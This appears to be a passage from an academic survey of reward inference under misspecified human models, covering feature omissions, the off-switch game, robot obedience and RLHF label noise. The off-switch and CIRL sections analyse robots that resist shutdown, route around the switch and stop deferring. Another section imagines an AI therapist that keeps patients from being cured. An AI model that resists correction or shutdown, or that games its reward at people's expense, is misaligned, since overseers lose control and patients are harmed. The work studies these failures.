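Suppose the robot considers three trajectories and two hypotheses about what they are worth to the person:

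| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value under hypothesis 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Value under hypothesis 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The hypotheses start out equally probable, and the person picks C for a reason that neither hypothesis includes. With $\beta$ fixed at 5, C has a probability of 0.7% under hypothesis 1 and 7.5% under hypothesis 2. Both probabilities are low, but the robot becomes about 92% sure of hypothesis 2. If the person picks C again for the same reason, the robot's confidence rises to 99%.

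Now suppose the robot also considers $\beta = 0$, with a prior probability of one half. If $\beta = 0$, neither hypothesis affects the choice, and each trajectory has a probability of one third. After the person picks C once, the robot is 89% sure that neither hypothesis explains the choice and only about 55% sure of hypothesis 2. After a second C, these figures are 97% and 51%, so more data now helps.

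However, the more cautious robot learns more slowly from people whose wishes are on the list. Someone who holds hypothesis 2 would usually pick B. One such choice makes the robot with fixed $\beta$ 99% sure of hypothesis 2, whereas the more cautious robot is 79% sure after one choice and 96% sure after three. The caution also fails if the unlisted reason happens to favour B, because the robot then can't distinguish that choice from one made by someone who holds hypothesis 2.

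### Inferring how far to trust the input

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) develops this idea into a general method. The robot treats $\beta$ as unknown and updates a joint belief over $\beta$ and the reward weights $\theta$. Doubling the weights and halving $\beta$ would give the same predictions, so the method fixes the length of the weight vector at one to make values of $\beta$ comparable. If the estimated $\beta$ is low for every weighting, none of them explains the input well.

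How the robot should respond then depends on the setting. A robot that shares a task with someone could stop and ask, while one that works alone under occasional correction could disregard the input and carry on. A planner that averages over its beliefs disregards the input automatically, because at $\beta = 0$ the input doesn't change the probabilities of the weights.

The joint update is too slow for pushes, which call for a response in real time. The 2018 paper therefore assumes that a person who wants to change a listed feature does so without wasting effort. It compares the actual push $u_H$ with the smallest push $u^*$ that would have changed the listed features by the same amount:

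$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\big(\lVert u_H\rVert^2 - \lVert u^*\rVert^2\big)}$$

where $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push. Suppose only the downward part of a push affects the distance from the table. A push of 5 units down and 1 sideways has an excess of $1^2 = 1$. A push of 5 down and 12 sideways has an excess of 144, so its $\hat\beta$ is 144 times lower. From recorded pushes whose purpose they knew, the researchers estimated how $\hat\beta$ relates to the chance that a push concerned a listed feature. The robot uses that chance to scale its update. If it is certain that the push concerned something else, the weights do not change.

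### Tests with demonstrations

For the tests with demonstrations, the robot's features were efficiency (the sum of squared speeds), distance from the table and distance from a laptop. It compared 19 weightings and nine values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 100. Bobu and colleagues first tried computer-generated demonstrations. A perfect demonstration of keeping close to the table led the robot to the correct weighting and the highest $\beta$. A perfect demonstration of keeping away from a person's body, which was not one of the robot's features, left the probability spread almost evenly over the weightings at the lowest values of $\beta$.

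Twelve people then guided the arm, which held a cup of coffee, from a shelf to just above a table, past the laptop. When they were told to keep it away from the laptop, the robot inferred a high $\beta$ for the correct weighting from ten of the twelve demonstrations. The other two came too close to the laptop. From all twelve combined, the robot still found the correct weighting, but the most probable $\beta$ was about 1, compared with 100 for the best single demonstration. When people were told to keep the arm away from their own bodies, the robot gave no weighting much probability and inferred a low $\beta$, as intended.

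Two further scenarios went less well. In one, the arm's start and end points stayed the same but the person began in a different position, so some trajectories that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop. From one of these, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. This is the problem of an unlisted reason that favours B. The robot's confidence was low for demonstrations that passed close to the laptop. It was also low for all twelve demonstrations together, though the robot's inference slightly favoured the person caring about the laptop.

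In the other scenario, the feature was listed but people demonstrated it poorly. The feature was the distance from the table summed over every point of the trajectory, so the best trajectory dropped straight to the table and then ran just above it. Most people lowered the cup gradually instead. A single demonstration was not enough to identify what people wanted, but all twelve together were.

### Tests with pushes

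Both papers report the same two experiments. In the first, twelve people pushed the robot arm to change its distance from the table, its distance from themselves or the angle of the cup. The arm followed a set path and did not learn from the pushes. The researchers then calculated what $\hat\beta$ would have been with different lists of features. It was significantly higher when the list included the feature the person meant to change ($p = 0.0017$), and close to zero when it did not. Pushes meant to change an unlisted feature still changed the listed ones noticeably, so a robot with fixed $\beta$ would have learned from those pushes.

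In the second experiment, twelve participants taught the arm four tasks with each method, without knowing how either worked. In two tasks the arm carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. The relevant feature was on the robot's list in one task of each pair. Participants saw the desired trajectory beforehand, so they were all trying to teach the same thing. Regret was the gap between the features of the desired trajectory and those of the actual one. When the feature was missing from the list, inferring $\beta$ significantly lowered regret ($p = 0.001$), and the weights moved around less ($p = 0.0025$). When it was on the list, the two methods had about the same regret ($p = 0.9991$).

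Participants also reported less unintended learning. The papers give $p = 0.0046$, but the degrees of freedom they list imply a value nearer 0.02. Participants' ratings of whether the arm completed the task or understood what they wanted did not differ significantly. That makes sense, because the method prevents unintended learning without teaching the arm what they wanted.

These are small studies of one kind of task with a handful of features. Bobu and colleagues point out a more basic limit: a richer list of features will nearly always contain some explanation for a single input, so detecting an omission then takes many inputs of different kinds. They suggest that a robot could switch to a richer list whenever $\beta$ is low for every weighting, but the 2018 paper notes that one correction is very little data for learning a new feature.

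### When the listed features are almost enough

Distance from a person's body, which the arm's list of features leaves out, may matter as much as any feature on it. Theorists have studied a milder case, in which some weighting of the listed features comes within $\varepsilon$ of the true reward for every action. Choosing the action that this weighting rates highest would lose at most $2\varepsilon$ of true reward compared with the best action, because the weighting can overrate the chosen action by at most $\varepsilon$ and underrate the best one by at most $\varepsilon$. Such a weighting is hard to find from limited data.

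Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, consider a learner that picks actions to test and observes their true rewards. With $d$ features, it can test about $4d \log\log d + 16$ well-chosen actions, fit the weights by least squares, and find an action within roughly $2\varepsilon(1+\sqrt{2d})$ of the best. For 1,000 features and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this comes to about 7,700 tests and a loss of up to 0.09. Guaranteeing a loss below some smaller $\delta$ can take at least

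$$\frac{1}{2}\exp\!\left(\frac{d-1}{8}\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}\Big)^{2}\right)$$

tests. For $\delta = 2\varepsilon$, or 0.002, that is about 18 trillion.

This is because a high-dimensional space has room for exponentially many directions that are almost at right angles to one another. Suppose each action has one of these directions as its features, and one action has a reward of 1 while all the others have 0. Using the good action's features as the weights predicts 1 for that action and almost 0 for the rest, so the features are nearly perfect. But testing any other action returns 0, which doesn't help identify the good one among those left. This is a worst case, and some sets of features are much easier. The factor of $\sqrt{d}$ also disappears in supervised learning, where a small average error is enough.

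In *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) study tasks with $H$ steps and a total reward between 0 and 1. They assume $d$ features approximate the expected future reward of every policy. If the approximation error is of order $\sqrt{H/d}$ or more, finding a near-optimal policy can require a number of attempts exponential in $H$, even when the learner knows exactly how its actions change the state. If the features are exact and the environment is deterministic, a polynomial number of attempts is enough.

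The two results are consistent. For ten steps and a thousand features, the threshold is around 0.1, ignoring constants. At that error, Lattimore and colleagues' $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$ is about 3.2, more than the total reward available, so their guarantee is vacuous. The guarantee is informative well below the threshold, and they extend it to tasks with many steps if the learner has a simulator it can start from any state. The problem remains without the assumption about features. Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that merely competing with the best policy in a given class can also take exponentially many samples.

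Both theories apply when the omission is small for every action and the learner observes true rewards. The arm is worse off in both respects, because it sees only what people do and has to interpret that through its list. But with a demonstration, it doesn't have to search for a good trajectory, and Du and colleagues find an exponential gap between reinforcement learning and imitation for this kind of problem.

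### Orders that no listed reward explains

A missing feature also affects whether a robot should obey. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, model a person who gives an order at each step and a robot that can follow or ignore it. The robot infers the person's reward weights from the orders so far and takes the action that looks best. If its model is correct, it does at least as well on average as a robot that always obeys, and it does better when the person makes mistakes.

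The result depends on having the right features. Suppose three actions have the features $(-1,-1)$, $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. The third action is best if the two weights have a positive sum, and the first is best if the sum is negative. No weights make the middle action the single best one, so the robot will not follow an order to take it. The order may still be sensible, because the middle action might be the only quiet one and the robot might have no feature for noise.

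In simulations with ten actions and ten relevant features, Milli and colleagues hid some of the features from the robot or added irrelevant ones. With features missing, the robot obeyed less than it should have and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. With extra features, it obeyed more than it would have with the correct list but eventually reached the best possible performance. They conclude that designers should err on the side of including too many features. However, extra features enlarge the set of candidate rewards, which then takes more human input to narrow down.

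They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each, whether weights fitted to that order alone would lead it to choose the ordered action. If they often would not, its list of features is probably incomplete, and the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this did better than acting on the inferred weights throughout when features were missing, and did no worse when the list was complete.

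The arm and this robot rely on a similar signal but respond in opposite ways. When the arm cannot explain a push, it gives way while the push lasts and then returns to its plan. This default is reasonable if the plan was acceptable, but bad if the person was trying to stop something dangerous. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who co-wrote the obedience paper, says in an interview with Filan (2021) that the choice between responses depends on how well the designers think they have identified the relevant features. He thinks a self-driving car should perhaps weigh an order before following it, since a driver who has not been paying attention may do worse than the car. Where the designers are less sure of the features, he favours general deference, at least for a long initial period.

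### Deference under a prior that leaves out the truth

The off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and others introduced in 2017, shows why a robot might have reason to let people stop it. The robot can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. Suppose it thinks the action is worth 2 with probability 0.7 and −3 with probability 0.3. Acting has an expected value of 0.5. Proposing the action has an expected value of 1.4 if the person knows the action's true value, because they will stop the robot in the bad case. The robot defers because it is uncertain and expects the person's decision to be informative.

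If the prior gives −3 a probability of zero, the robot loses this reason to defer. It is sure that the action is worth 2, and if it thinks people press the switch by mistake 1% of the time, deferring is worth only 1.98. Pressing the switch does not change its mind either, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability from zero. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that uncertainty is necessary for a robot to leave its off-switch alone when the human is not fully rational. The paper assumes that both sides know the prior, and leaves to future work how the results depend on the choice of prior.

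*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how an error in the reward can do the same damage in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game. In its example, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. The robot has a 10% chance of containing a sign error that turns this formula into $2 + 52\theta$. A robot with the error values the risky action at either 2 or 54, and so always takes it. When $\theta = 1$, the true value is −50, which is not among the possibilities the robot considers. The error and $\theta = 1$ occur together in 5% of games, and these games contribute −2.5 to the human's average payoff, enough to make it negative.

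Adding an off-switch does not help, since the faulty robot still expects at least 2 from carrying on. Programming it to always obey the switch raises the value of the game to 0.9, but the robot will still take a route on which nobody can press the switch if one is available. If it gets a large reward for shutting down, it shuts down even when it is working properly. If the reward only equals what it expects to lose by shutting down, any small benefit from avoiding the switch is enough to make it do so. Carey's games all use the sign error, but he says that a trivial modification would produce the same problems with a wrong prior.

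Carey also finds a gap in the test for missing features. Suppose the robot's software treats a good action and a bad one as the same, and always performs the bad one. The person keeps ordering the good action, and the robot predicts each order perfectly, so the test finds nothing wrong. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. The off-switch result is also sensitive to other assumptions. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* makes minor changes to three of them (that the game happens once, that the human is rational and that feedback is free) and finds that the robot can stop deferring.

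*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports an exchange about a related argument between Stuart Russell, who also co-wrote the off-switch paper, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky argued that an AI system will eventually have all the evidence worth collecting and will then act on its best estimate of human values, and that it will resist shutdown because it expects to reach that point. Russell replied that this leads to disaster only if the prior gives the truth a probability of zero, and that a designer should start from a weak prior that does not. He added that even if the prior excluded the true utility function, it might include one whose pursuit gives people 99.9% of the value they could have had, which would probably still be far more than they could achieve on their own. Yudkowsky answered that any learning rule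 anyone can currently state will settle on something far from human values.

Russell's 99.9% measures the error by its consequences, so he is assuming that the loss is small. This leaves open whether the mistakes designers actually make are small in that sense. The mistake in Carey's example is a single wrong sign, and it causes a loss of 50 when the most anyone can gain is 2. A weak prior would have to cover errors in the form of the reward as well as in its parameters, and Carey doubts that a system could reason over so many possibilities.

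A broader prior also gives the robot more ways to explain a puzzling order. Either the person has made a mistake or they care about something the robot does not represent. When Filan asked whether a robot could tell which, Hadfield-Menell answered that in some cases it could not. His example is a pattern of brain activity that reliably predicts what someone will do next. The pattern might reflect a goal or trigger a tic that the person dislikes and cannot stop, and observation alone does not show which. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their method, since $\beta$ also comes out low when the list of features is complete but the assumed model of human error is wrong.

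## Inferring goals with the wrong model of human irrationality

Even a robot with a complete list of features needs an assumption about how people act on what they want. If that assumption leaves out some human weakness, the robot can explain the resulting behaviour only by changing its estimate of the person's goals.

### An impatient demonstrator

Suppose two places in a building give a visitor a reward on every step after she arrives. The near one is two steps away and gives 1 per step, and the far one is ten steps away and gives 3. On reflection, the visitor would discount later rewards by a factor of 0.98 per step, which makes the far place better. In the moment, she is impatient and acts as if the factor were 0.8. The eight extra steps multiply the far reward by $0.8^8 \approx 0.17$, which reduces it from 3 to about 0.5, less than the near reward of 1, so she stops at the near place.

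A learner that assumes optimal behaviour with a discount factor of 0.98 per step shrinks the far reward only to $0.98^8 \approx 0.85$ of its value. It therefore infers from the visitor's stop that the far place is worth less than 1/0.85, or about 1.18. A robot that acts on this estimate will not walk even eight extra steps to the far place, although up to 54 would be worthwhile. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, simulated impatient demonstrators much like this visitor.

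### Which errors a behavioural model tolerates

A behavioural model is a function $f$ that turns a reward function into a policy. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the person by a second function $g$. Someone whose true reward is $R^*$ behaves according to $g(R^*)$. With unlimited data, the learner settles on a reward $R_h$ that would produce the same behaviour under its own model:

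$$f(R_h) = g(R^*)$$

The model is robust to the error if every such $R_h$ is equivalent to $R^*$. Equivalence can be weak, meaning that the two rewards have the same optimal policies in the given environment, or strong, meaning that they rank all policies in the same order. If $f$ recovers the reward up to equivalence when it is correct, then $f$ is robust to $g$ exactly when the person acts as $f$ predicts for some reward equivalent to their own.

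Skalse and Abate apply this test to optimality, Boltzmann rationality and maximal causal entropy. Maximal causal entropy assumes that people maximise reward plus a bonus for keeping their present and future choices random.

| Assumed model | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None (even a correct model does not recover the ranking) |
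| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if every action has some chance and the best ones are the most likely | A wrong noise level $\beta$ |
| Maximal causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on the bonus |

A wrong $\beta$ is harmless because it multiplies every inferred reward by the same factor. Other errors can leave the best action ranked first but put the rest in the wrong order. Suppose three actions are worth 3, 2 and 0, and someone picks them 50%, 10% and 40% of the time, perhaps because the third is advertised. Fitting the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$ gives the actions relative values of 0, −1.6 and −0.2. A robot that relies on these values and cannot take the first action will take the third, which is the worst.

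The Boltzmann model's tolerance in the middle column is also of limited use. If the best action in each state is the one people take most often, a robot in the same environment could copy that action without inferring any reward. The main reason to infer a reward is to act in new environments, but Skalse and Abate prove that none of the three models guarantees the right optimal policies there, even when the model of the person is correct. The tolerance doesn't cover the impatient visitor at all, because her most frequent choice is not the best one.

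### A slightly wrong discount rate or environment

Under any of the three models, any error in the discount rate or the environment's transition probabilities, however small, can lead the learner to infer the wrong reward. Suppose a person can go straight to a destination, which is worth 1, or take a two-step detour. Under reward A, both steps of the detour are worth 0. Under reward B, the first is worth −900 and the second 1,000. If the person's discount rate is 0.90, the detour is worth exactly 0 under both rewards, so the person behaves identically under A and B, and the learner has to return the same answer for both. If the learner assumes a rate of 0.91, however, B's detour is worth −900 + 910 = 10. The detour is then the best choice under B and the worst under A, so the learner must be wrong about one of them. If the two rates differed by only 0.0001, making B's rewards a hundred times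 larger would have the same effect.

An error about the environment has a similar effect. On a slippery floor, someone who steps right is equally likely to land directly to the right, or diagonally up or down from there. A reward of 1 for all three outcomes has the same average as a reward of −1 for the straight step and 2 for each diagonal, so people on the slippery floor behave the same under both rewards. On a dry floor, where every step is straight, stepping right earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second.

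Skalse and Abate find the result about discounting surprising, since designers often choose the discount rate somewhat arbitrarily. Published estimates of how people discount also vary a good deal.

Equivalence does not separate small errors in the reward from large ones, so in 2024 Skalse and Abate repeated the analysis with a distance between rewards that runs from 0 to 1. To compute it, they remove the parts of each reward that never affect the ranking of policies, scale what remains to length one, and take half the Euclidean distance between the results. The distance is 0 when two rewards rank policies the same way, 1 when they rank them in opposite orders, and near 0.5 for most pairs. Up to constant factors, it gives upper and lower bounds on the worst loss from optimising one reward in place of the other, measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies.

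On this scale, a wrong $\beta$ still causes no error, but if the discount rate or a transition probability is even slightly wrong, no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible. A further theorem shows that for every continuous behavioural model, including Boltzmann rationality and causal entropy, an arbitrarily small change in a person's action probabilities can bring the inferred reward arbitrarily close to the opposite of the true one.

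This happens when people are nearly indifferent. With $\beta = 1$, someone who values tea 0.01 above coffee picks tea 50.25% of the time. If that figure drops by half a percentage point, the learner infers a preference for coffee. Measured by the distance, this is a complete reversal, although the person loses only 0.01 by getting coffee instead of tea. Considering only large rewards does not help, because a large reward may consist almost entirely of parts that do not affect the ranking.

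The loss in the detour example also depends on the size of the rewards. If no single reward can exceed 10, raising the discount rate from 0.90 to 0.91 changes the detour's value by at most 0.1. The theorems rule out any guarantee that the learner gets the ranking roughly right, but they do not show that people typically have huge rewards that cancel out.

### When a small bias causes a large error

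Hong and colleagues use different measures and reach a more hopeful conclusion. Their learner picks the reward parameters $\theta$ that make the recorded actions most probable. They measure reward error as the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters, and human-model error as the KL divergence between the person's action probabilities and the assumed ones.

Their first result is negative. In any task with continuous actions, for any assumed model, any dataset and any $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a person who stays within $\varepsilon$ of the model in every state and for every reward, yet the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters is more than half the largest possible. Each recorded action is the single most likely one for that person, so untypical slips do not explain the error.

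The proof constructs such a person by changing the assumed model only in tiny intervals around the recorded actions. In the example, an action is a number $a$ between 0 and 1, and its reward is $a^{\theta}(1-a)^{1-\theta}$. A person with $\theta$ near 0 prefers low numbers, and a person with $\theta$ near 1 prefers high ones. People with $\theta$ below 0.001 also have a quirk that makes actions in a very narrow interval around 0.99 a billion times likelier than the Boltzmann model predicts. If the data consist of one of these people taking the action 0.99, the learner concludes that $\theta$ is close to 1 when it is actually close to 0.

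If the interval is a trillionth wide, this person lands in it about once in 1,700 choices, and the KL divergence is only about 0.01. The case is contrived because, although the recorded action is the peak of the person's distribution, the peak is so narrow that a real dataset would hardly ever consist of that action. Hong and colleagues make the same point and doubt that such cases arise in practice.

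Their second result gives a proportional bound. Let $\pi^*$ be the person's policy and $\tilde\pi$ the assumed one, both under the true reward, and average over the datasets the person might produce and the states the person visits. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big]$$

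This requires a single best-fitting $\theta$ and strong log-concavity. Strong log-concavity means that, as $\theta$ varies, the log-probability of each action curves downwards at a rate of at least $c$ everywhere, so it can have only one peak. Roughly, once raising a reward has made an action less likely, raising it further must not make the action more likely again. Hong and colleagues give a small navigation task that violates this condition, in which going up is optimal when $\theta$ is below 4 or above 6 but not in between.

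Even when the condition holds, the multiplier $2/c$ can be large. For a Boltzmann choice with $\beta = 1$ between two options whose rewards differ by $\theta$, the curvature is 0.25 at $\theta = 0$ but only 0.0066 at $\theta = 5$, where the person almost always makes the same choice. If the difference can be as large as 5, the multiplier is about 300.

For specific biases, Hong and colleagues bound the KL divergence in turn. With $|A|$ actions, rewards of at most $R_{\max}$, a true discount rate $\gamma^*$ and an assumed rate $\tilde\gamma$, it is at most

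$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\;|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*|$$

With five actions, rewards up to 1 and rates of 0.98 and 0.97, this bound is about 167, which is far too large to be informative. The bound for a person with false beliefs about the environment has the same form, with $(1-\gamma)^2$ in the denominator.

This linear bound is compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorem that an arbitrarily small error in the discount rate can ruin the inference. Rewards A and B in the detour example produce identical behaviour, so the likelihood is flat between them, and Hong and colleagues' assumptions exclude such pairs. Skalse and Abate object that real problems rarely have a unique best-fitting reward, that strong log-concavity is an opaque condition, and that squared distance between parameters is a poor measure of how differently rewards rank policies. These are fair criticisms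 of the bound as a general guarantee, but its assumptions are more plausible when a designer already knows most of the reward and needs to infer only one or two parameters.

### Tests with simulated and real people

In experiments by Hong and colleagues, a learner had to infer the value of a goal in three grids of 8 by 4 squares, given a safer waypoint worth 1 and squares of lava in which the agent could get stuck. Moves went astray 30% of the time. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated that risk and headed for the goal too readily, while others were impatient and preferred the waypoint. As each bias was gradually increased, the error in the inferred reward rose with the divergence between the demonstrator and the assumed model, but less than proportionally.

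The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. The learner had to infer where the pad was. One group of simulated players misjudged how strongly the engines push sideways, and another had not finished learning the game.

For the test with real people, Hong and colleagues recorded ten players and trained a single policy to imitate them all. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The assumed model began as a near-optimal player, and the researchers gradually mixed in the imitation policy. As they did, the inferred position of the pad became steadily more accurate, with no sign that a small error in the model caused a large one in the reward. But the demonstrator was a model of the ten players, the reward had only one unknown number, and the assumed model improved by moving directly towards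 the demonstrator's policy. A designer who adopts the wrong psychological theory may make errors of a different kind.

A more recent theorem, from *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), measures the person's mistakes by how much they reduce the reward. The learner chooses the environments in which an expert demonstrates a task, for example by changing the friction of the objects a robot handles. The algorithm first tries every available environment, then picks the one that would reveal most about the parts of the reward still uncertain. The loss from acting on the inferred reward in any of these environments shrinks roughly as $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of rounds. In tests, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives.

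The main analysis assumes an expert who is optimal apart from a known level of randomness. Villin and colleagues report that when this assumption fails, there is an additional error proportional to the expert's suboptimality. Getting the level of randomness wrong also violates the assumption. This was harmless for Skalse and Abate, but it matters here because the objective includes a bonus for randomness, so doubling every reward changes how random the best policy should be. The penalty in RLHF similarly makes the best policy depend on the scale of the rewards.

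This is graceful degradation when the expert's mistakes are minor, but it is less reassuring for a smoker or a compulsive gambler, whose mistakes are serious by their own standards.

### Options the person never considered

People also choose badly because they overlook options. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught her eye, without noticing a cheaper pack with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. Suppose the robot initially considers "likes flashy packs" and "likes good value" equally likely, and under each hypothesis the favoured pack is two units better. With $\beta = 1$, her purchase makes it 88% sure of the wrong hypothesis. If it knew that she saw only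 one pack, it would still consider the two hypotheses equally likely after the purchase.

In simulations, Freedman and colleagues gave a person and a robot different ideas of which routes across a grid were possible. The person demonstrated the best route they knew of, and the robot used the Boltzmann model to infer the reward. Regret is how much less true reward the robot earns than one that knows the person's real options, so negative regret means the robot's mistake about those options helped.

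| Routes the robot thinks the person had | Could the person take the best route? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the averages reflect a minority of trials in which the robot changed its behaviour. In the last row, one trial had a regret of 24.7.

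Mistakes about which options the person had do little harm when the person could take the best route. Freedman and colleagues prove that if the person would give the same demonstration from either set of options, and each set is equally likely to be the person's or the robot's, the expected regret is zero, because swapping the two sets turns any loss into an equal gain. The worst cases arise when the person's route is the worst of those the robot considers. In one, the person had only two long routes through lava and chose the slightly better one. The robot knew of shorter routes with less lava but not of the person's other option, so it inferred that the person liked both lava and longer routes.

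Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming too many options, which makes the last row less likely and tends to leave the robot underconfident instead of overconfident. This does not help in the peanut example, where the shopper saw only one pack and the robot's list is already too long. A fifth grid shows a more realistic version of the problem. The simulated person considered only routes that end at the goal, as the word "goal" suggests, while the robot also considered a route that avoided the lava altogether but never reached the goal. This difference alone produced a regret of 0.67.

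### Means mistaken for ends

RLHF's reward model, too, depends on the assumption that people compare two pieces of behaviour by the reward each contains. But people also consider what each will lead to. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025), Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. An assistant should cook more vegetables if she likes them, but look for healthier ice cream if she dislikes vegetables and eats them for her health.

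Marklund and colleagues prove that a standard method of reward learning can learn value instead of reward. Suppose people compare single steps from the same state and judge each by the value $V$ of the state it leads to, meaning all the reward they expect from there on. They then choose the first step with probability $\sigma(V(s_1) - V(s_2))$. The learner assumes this probability is $\sigma(\hat r(s_1) - \hat r(s_2))$, so its best fit is $\hat r = V$ plus a constant. When people compare longer clips of behaviour, it learns a mixture of reward and value.

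They show the harm in a task with three states. The common state has a reward of 0, the means has −1 and the end has a large reward $M$. In the common state, an attempt to move on succeeds with probability $\epsilon$. At the means the agent can stay or go on to the end, and from the end it always returns to the common state. With $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 1/15$, values that Marklund and colleagues use for illustration, the best policy always tries to move on. A full cycle then lasts 17 steps on average and earns a total reward of 19, or about 1.12 per step.

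Under that policy, the means is worth 16.8 more than the common state and the end is worth 18.9 more. Suppose the learned reward is 85% true reward and 15% value:

$$\hat r(\text{means}) = 0.85(-1) + 0.15(16.8) \approx 1.7, \qquad \hat r(\text{end}) = 0.85(20) + 0.15(18.9) \approx 19.8$$

Under the learned reward, the full cycle now yields about 1.26 per step, but staying at the means yields 1.7, so the agent stays there permanently. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst possible.

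With these numbers, the switch happens when value makes up about 13% of the mixture. Below that share, the agent behaves perfectly. If $M = 1{,}000$ and $\epsilon = 1/1{,}000$, a share of 0.2% is enough to cause the switch. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed share, however small, a large enough $M$ and a small enough $\epsilon$ lead to the worst result. The loss can jump this suddenly without any adversarial quirk in the person, but only in an environment where the agent cannot return often to what people want and can linger at a step on the way.

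In a real example from a 2018 experiment with learned rewards, an agent playing the arcade game Montezuma's Revenge had to climb a ladder on its way to a key, but stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that keeps asking patients to resist a compulsion for a minute and never builds up to a cure, because a cured patient stops coming. They acknowledge that real learned rewards will rarely be exact mixtures of reward and value, and leave a theorem for richer environments to future work.

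Value need not cause this problem if the agent is rewarded for changes in it. The ranking of policies stays the same if the reward adds the discounted value of the state the agent enters and subtracts the value of the state it leaves. The agent would then gain something once by climbing the ladder, and climbing down would cancel the gain. But from comparisons of the kind in the theorem, the learner learns the level of the value rather than the change in it. An alternative is to fit a model in which people judge a clip by its rewards plus the value of its final state, but the learner then has to estimate what people expect as well as what they want.

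### Labels with no settled preference behind them

All these models assume that a person's choices come from some reward, however badly the person pursues it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many of the labels used in RLHF do not reflect a genuine preference. They draw on decades of survey research, beginning with a 1964 study by Philip Converse in which people gave almost unrelated answers to the same political questions at different times. Some respondents have no opinion and answer to be cooperative. Others form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

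Ghafouri and colleagues looked for signs of this in PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets in which the same person sometimes rated two very similar items on a 100-point scale. The ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of these pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

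The researchers then classified 44 cases in PRISM where someone had given clearly different ratings to an identical exchange. They attributed 25 to the person having no preference, 14 to preferences made up on the spot, four to confusion about the task, and one to a real but unsettled view. Because these cases were selected for inconsistency, the proportions can't be used to estimate how common empty labels are overall.

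Purely random answers would do limited damage. Suppose response A beats response B by two units of reward, so people with a real preference choose it 88% of the time. If 30% of labels are coin tosses, A wins 77% of comparisons, and fitting the Bradley-Terry model gives a lead of 1.2. The order is still right, but the noise shrinks large differences proportionally more than small ones, so a true lead of four units becomes 1.6. This matters if a policy has to weigh a small chance of something very bad against many small benefits.

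Ghafouri and colleagues find that the inconsistency is not purely random. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half, and removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Part of the 13-point gap may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators improves a reward model.

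They consider the objection that a richer noise model could absorb these effects, for example by giving each annotator a separate reliability. They reply that a label with no preference behind it should be excluded, while a preference that depends on wording requires a better question, and a single noise parameter does not distinguish the two cases. Inattention does not fully explain the inconsistencies, which persist among people who pass attention checks. Repeating a small share of items would reveal many of these problems with little extra labelling, but it would not reveal annotators who consistently read "helpful" in different ways.

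### Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from irrationality

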